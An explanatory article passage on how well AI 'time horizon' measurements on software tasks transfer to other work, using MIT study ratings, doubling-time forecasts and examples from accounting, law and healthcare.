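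The MIT study partly answers this objection, because it includes 6,510 ratings of management tasks and 5,235 from healthcare practitioners. But its researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, and they gave the models all the information they needed. The study did not cover work that depends on opening files or on repeated conversations with other people.

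Such information can matter a lot even for email. Most emails take less than an hour to write, but a model with a one-hour horizon can write them fluently and still be unable to take over someone's inbox. Ho looked at emails he had received and found that AI usually lacked something the writer knew, such as what two people had said at a meeting or which job offers the writer would consider. Providing that information might require recording people's conversations.

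METR expects time horizons on all economically valuable tasks to "range over several orders of magnitude". If the horizon on another task is a thousand times shorter than in software, a ten-hour horizon in software corresponds to 36 seconds on that task. Reaching ten hours there would take about ten doublings, so a forecast depends on how fast the task's horizon grows at least as much as on its current level. Ten doublings would take a little over three years at four months each, but almost 17 years at the 20 months METR found for self-driving.

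### Ten hours of software, and three other jobs

Suppose METR reports that a new model has a time horizon of ten hours on software. If the human completion times behind that figure are off by as much as ErnestScribbler considered possible, the true value, even for software, could be from about four to 23 hours.

An accountant who spends ten hours preparing a company's annual accounts might check the ledger, work in an accounting program, ask a colleague about a missing payment and write a note explaining the results. The software horizon suggests that the model could write a script to compare the ledger with the bank records, but not that it has a 50% chance of completing the whole job. For written work, the 55.6% success rate in business and finance is a better guide, though it comes from older models. If the accounting program can be used only through its on-screen interface, and the 2025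 gap still holds, the relevant horizon would be between 6 and 15 minutes, though it may well be longer by now. None of these benchmarks tests whether the model would know which colleague to ask about the missing payment.

Even the idea of a horizon may mislead a lawyer. The MIT study found no clear relationship between the length of a legal task and the chance of success, so giving the model a ten-minute letter instead of a ten-hour brief might not make failure less likely. That result comes from only 600 ratings, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a decline in success rate as steep as the one in computing. A law firm would learn more by giving the model 50 of its past tasks and having lawyers grade the results. If a new model's software horizon is several times that of the one the firm tried last year, the firm has a good reason to repeat the test, but not to assume the same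 improvement in legal work.

In the healthcare group, which includes nursing, models succeeded 64.9% of the time, nine percentage points more than in computing. This figure covers only written tasks, such as drafting instructions for a patient who is going home. A hospital choosing a model to write these instructions could reasonably expect one that is far better at code to write better instructions too, but it should test both models if their scores are close. The hospital cannot tell from the software horizon whether an AI system could examine a wound, lift a patient safely or notice that someone who says they are fine is getting worse.
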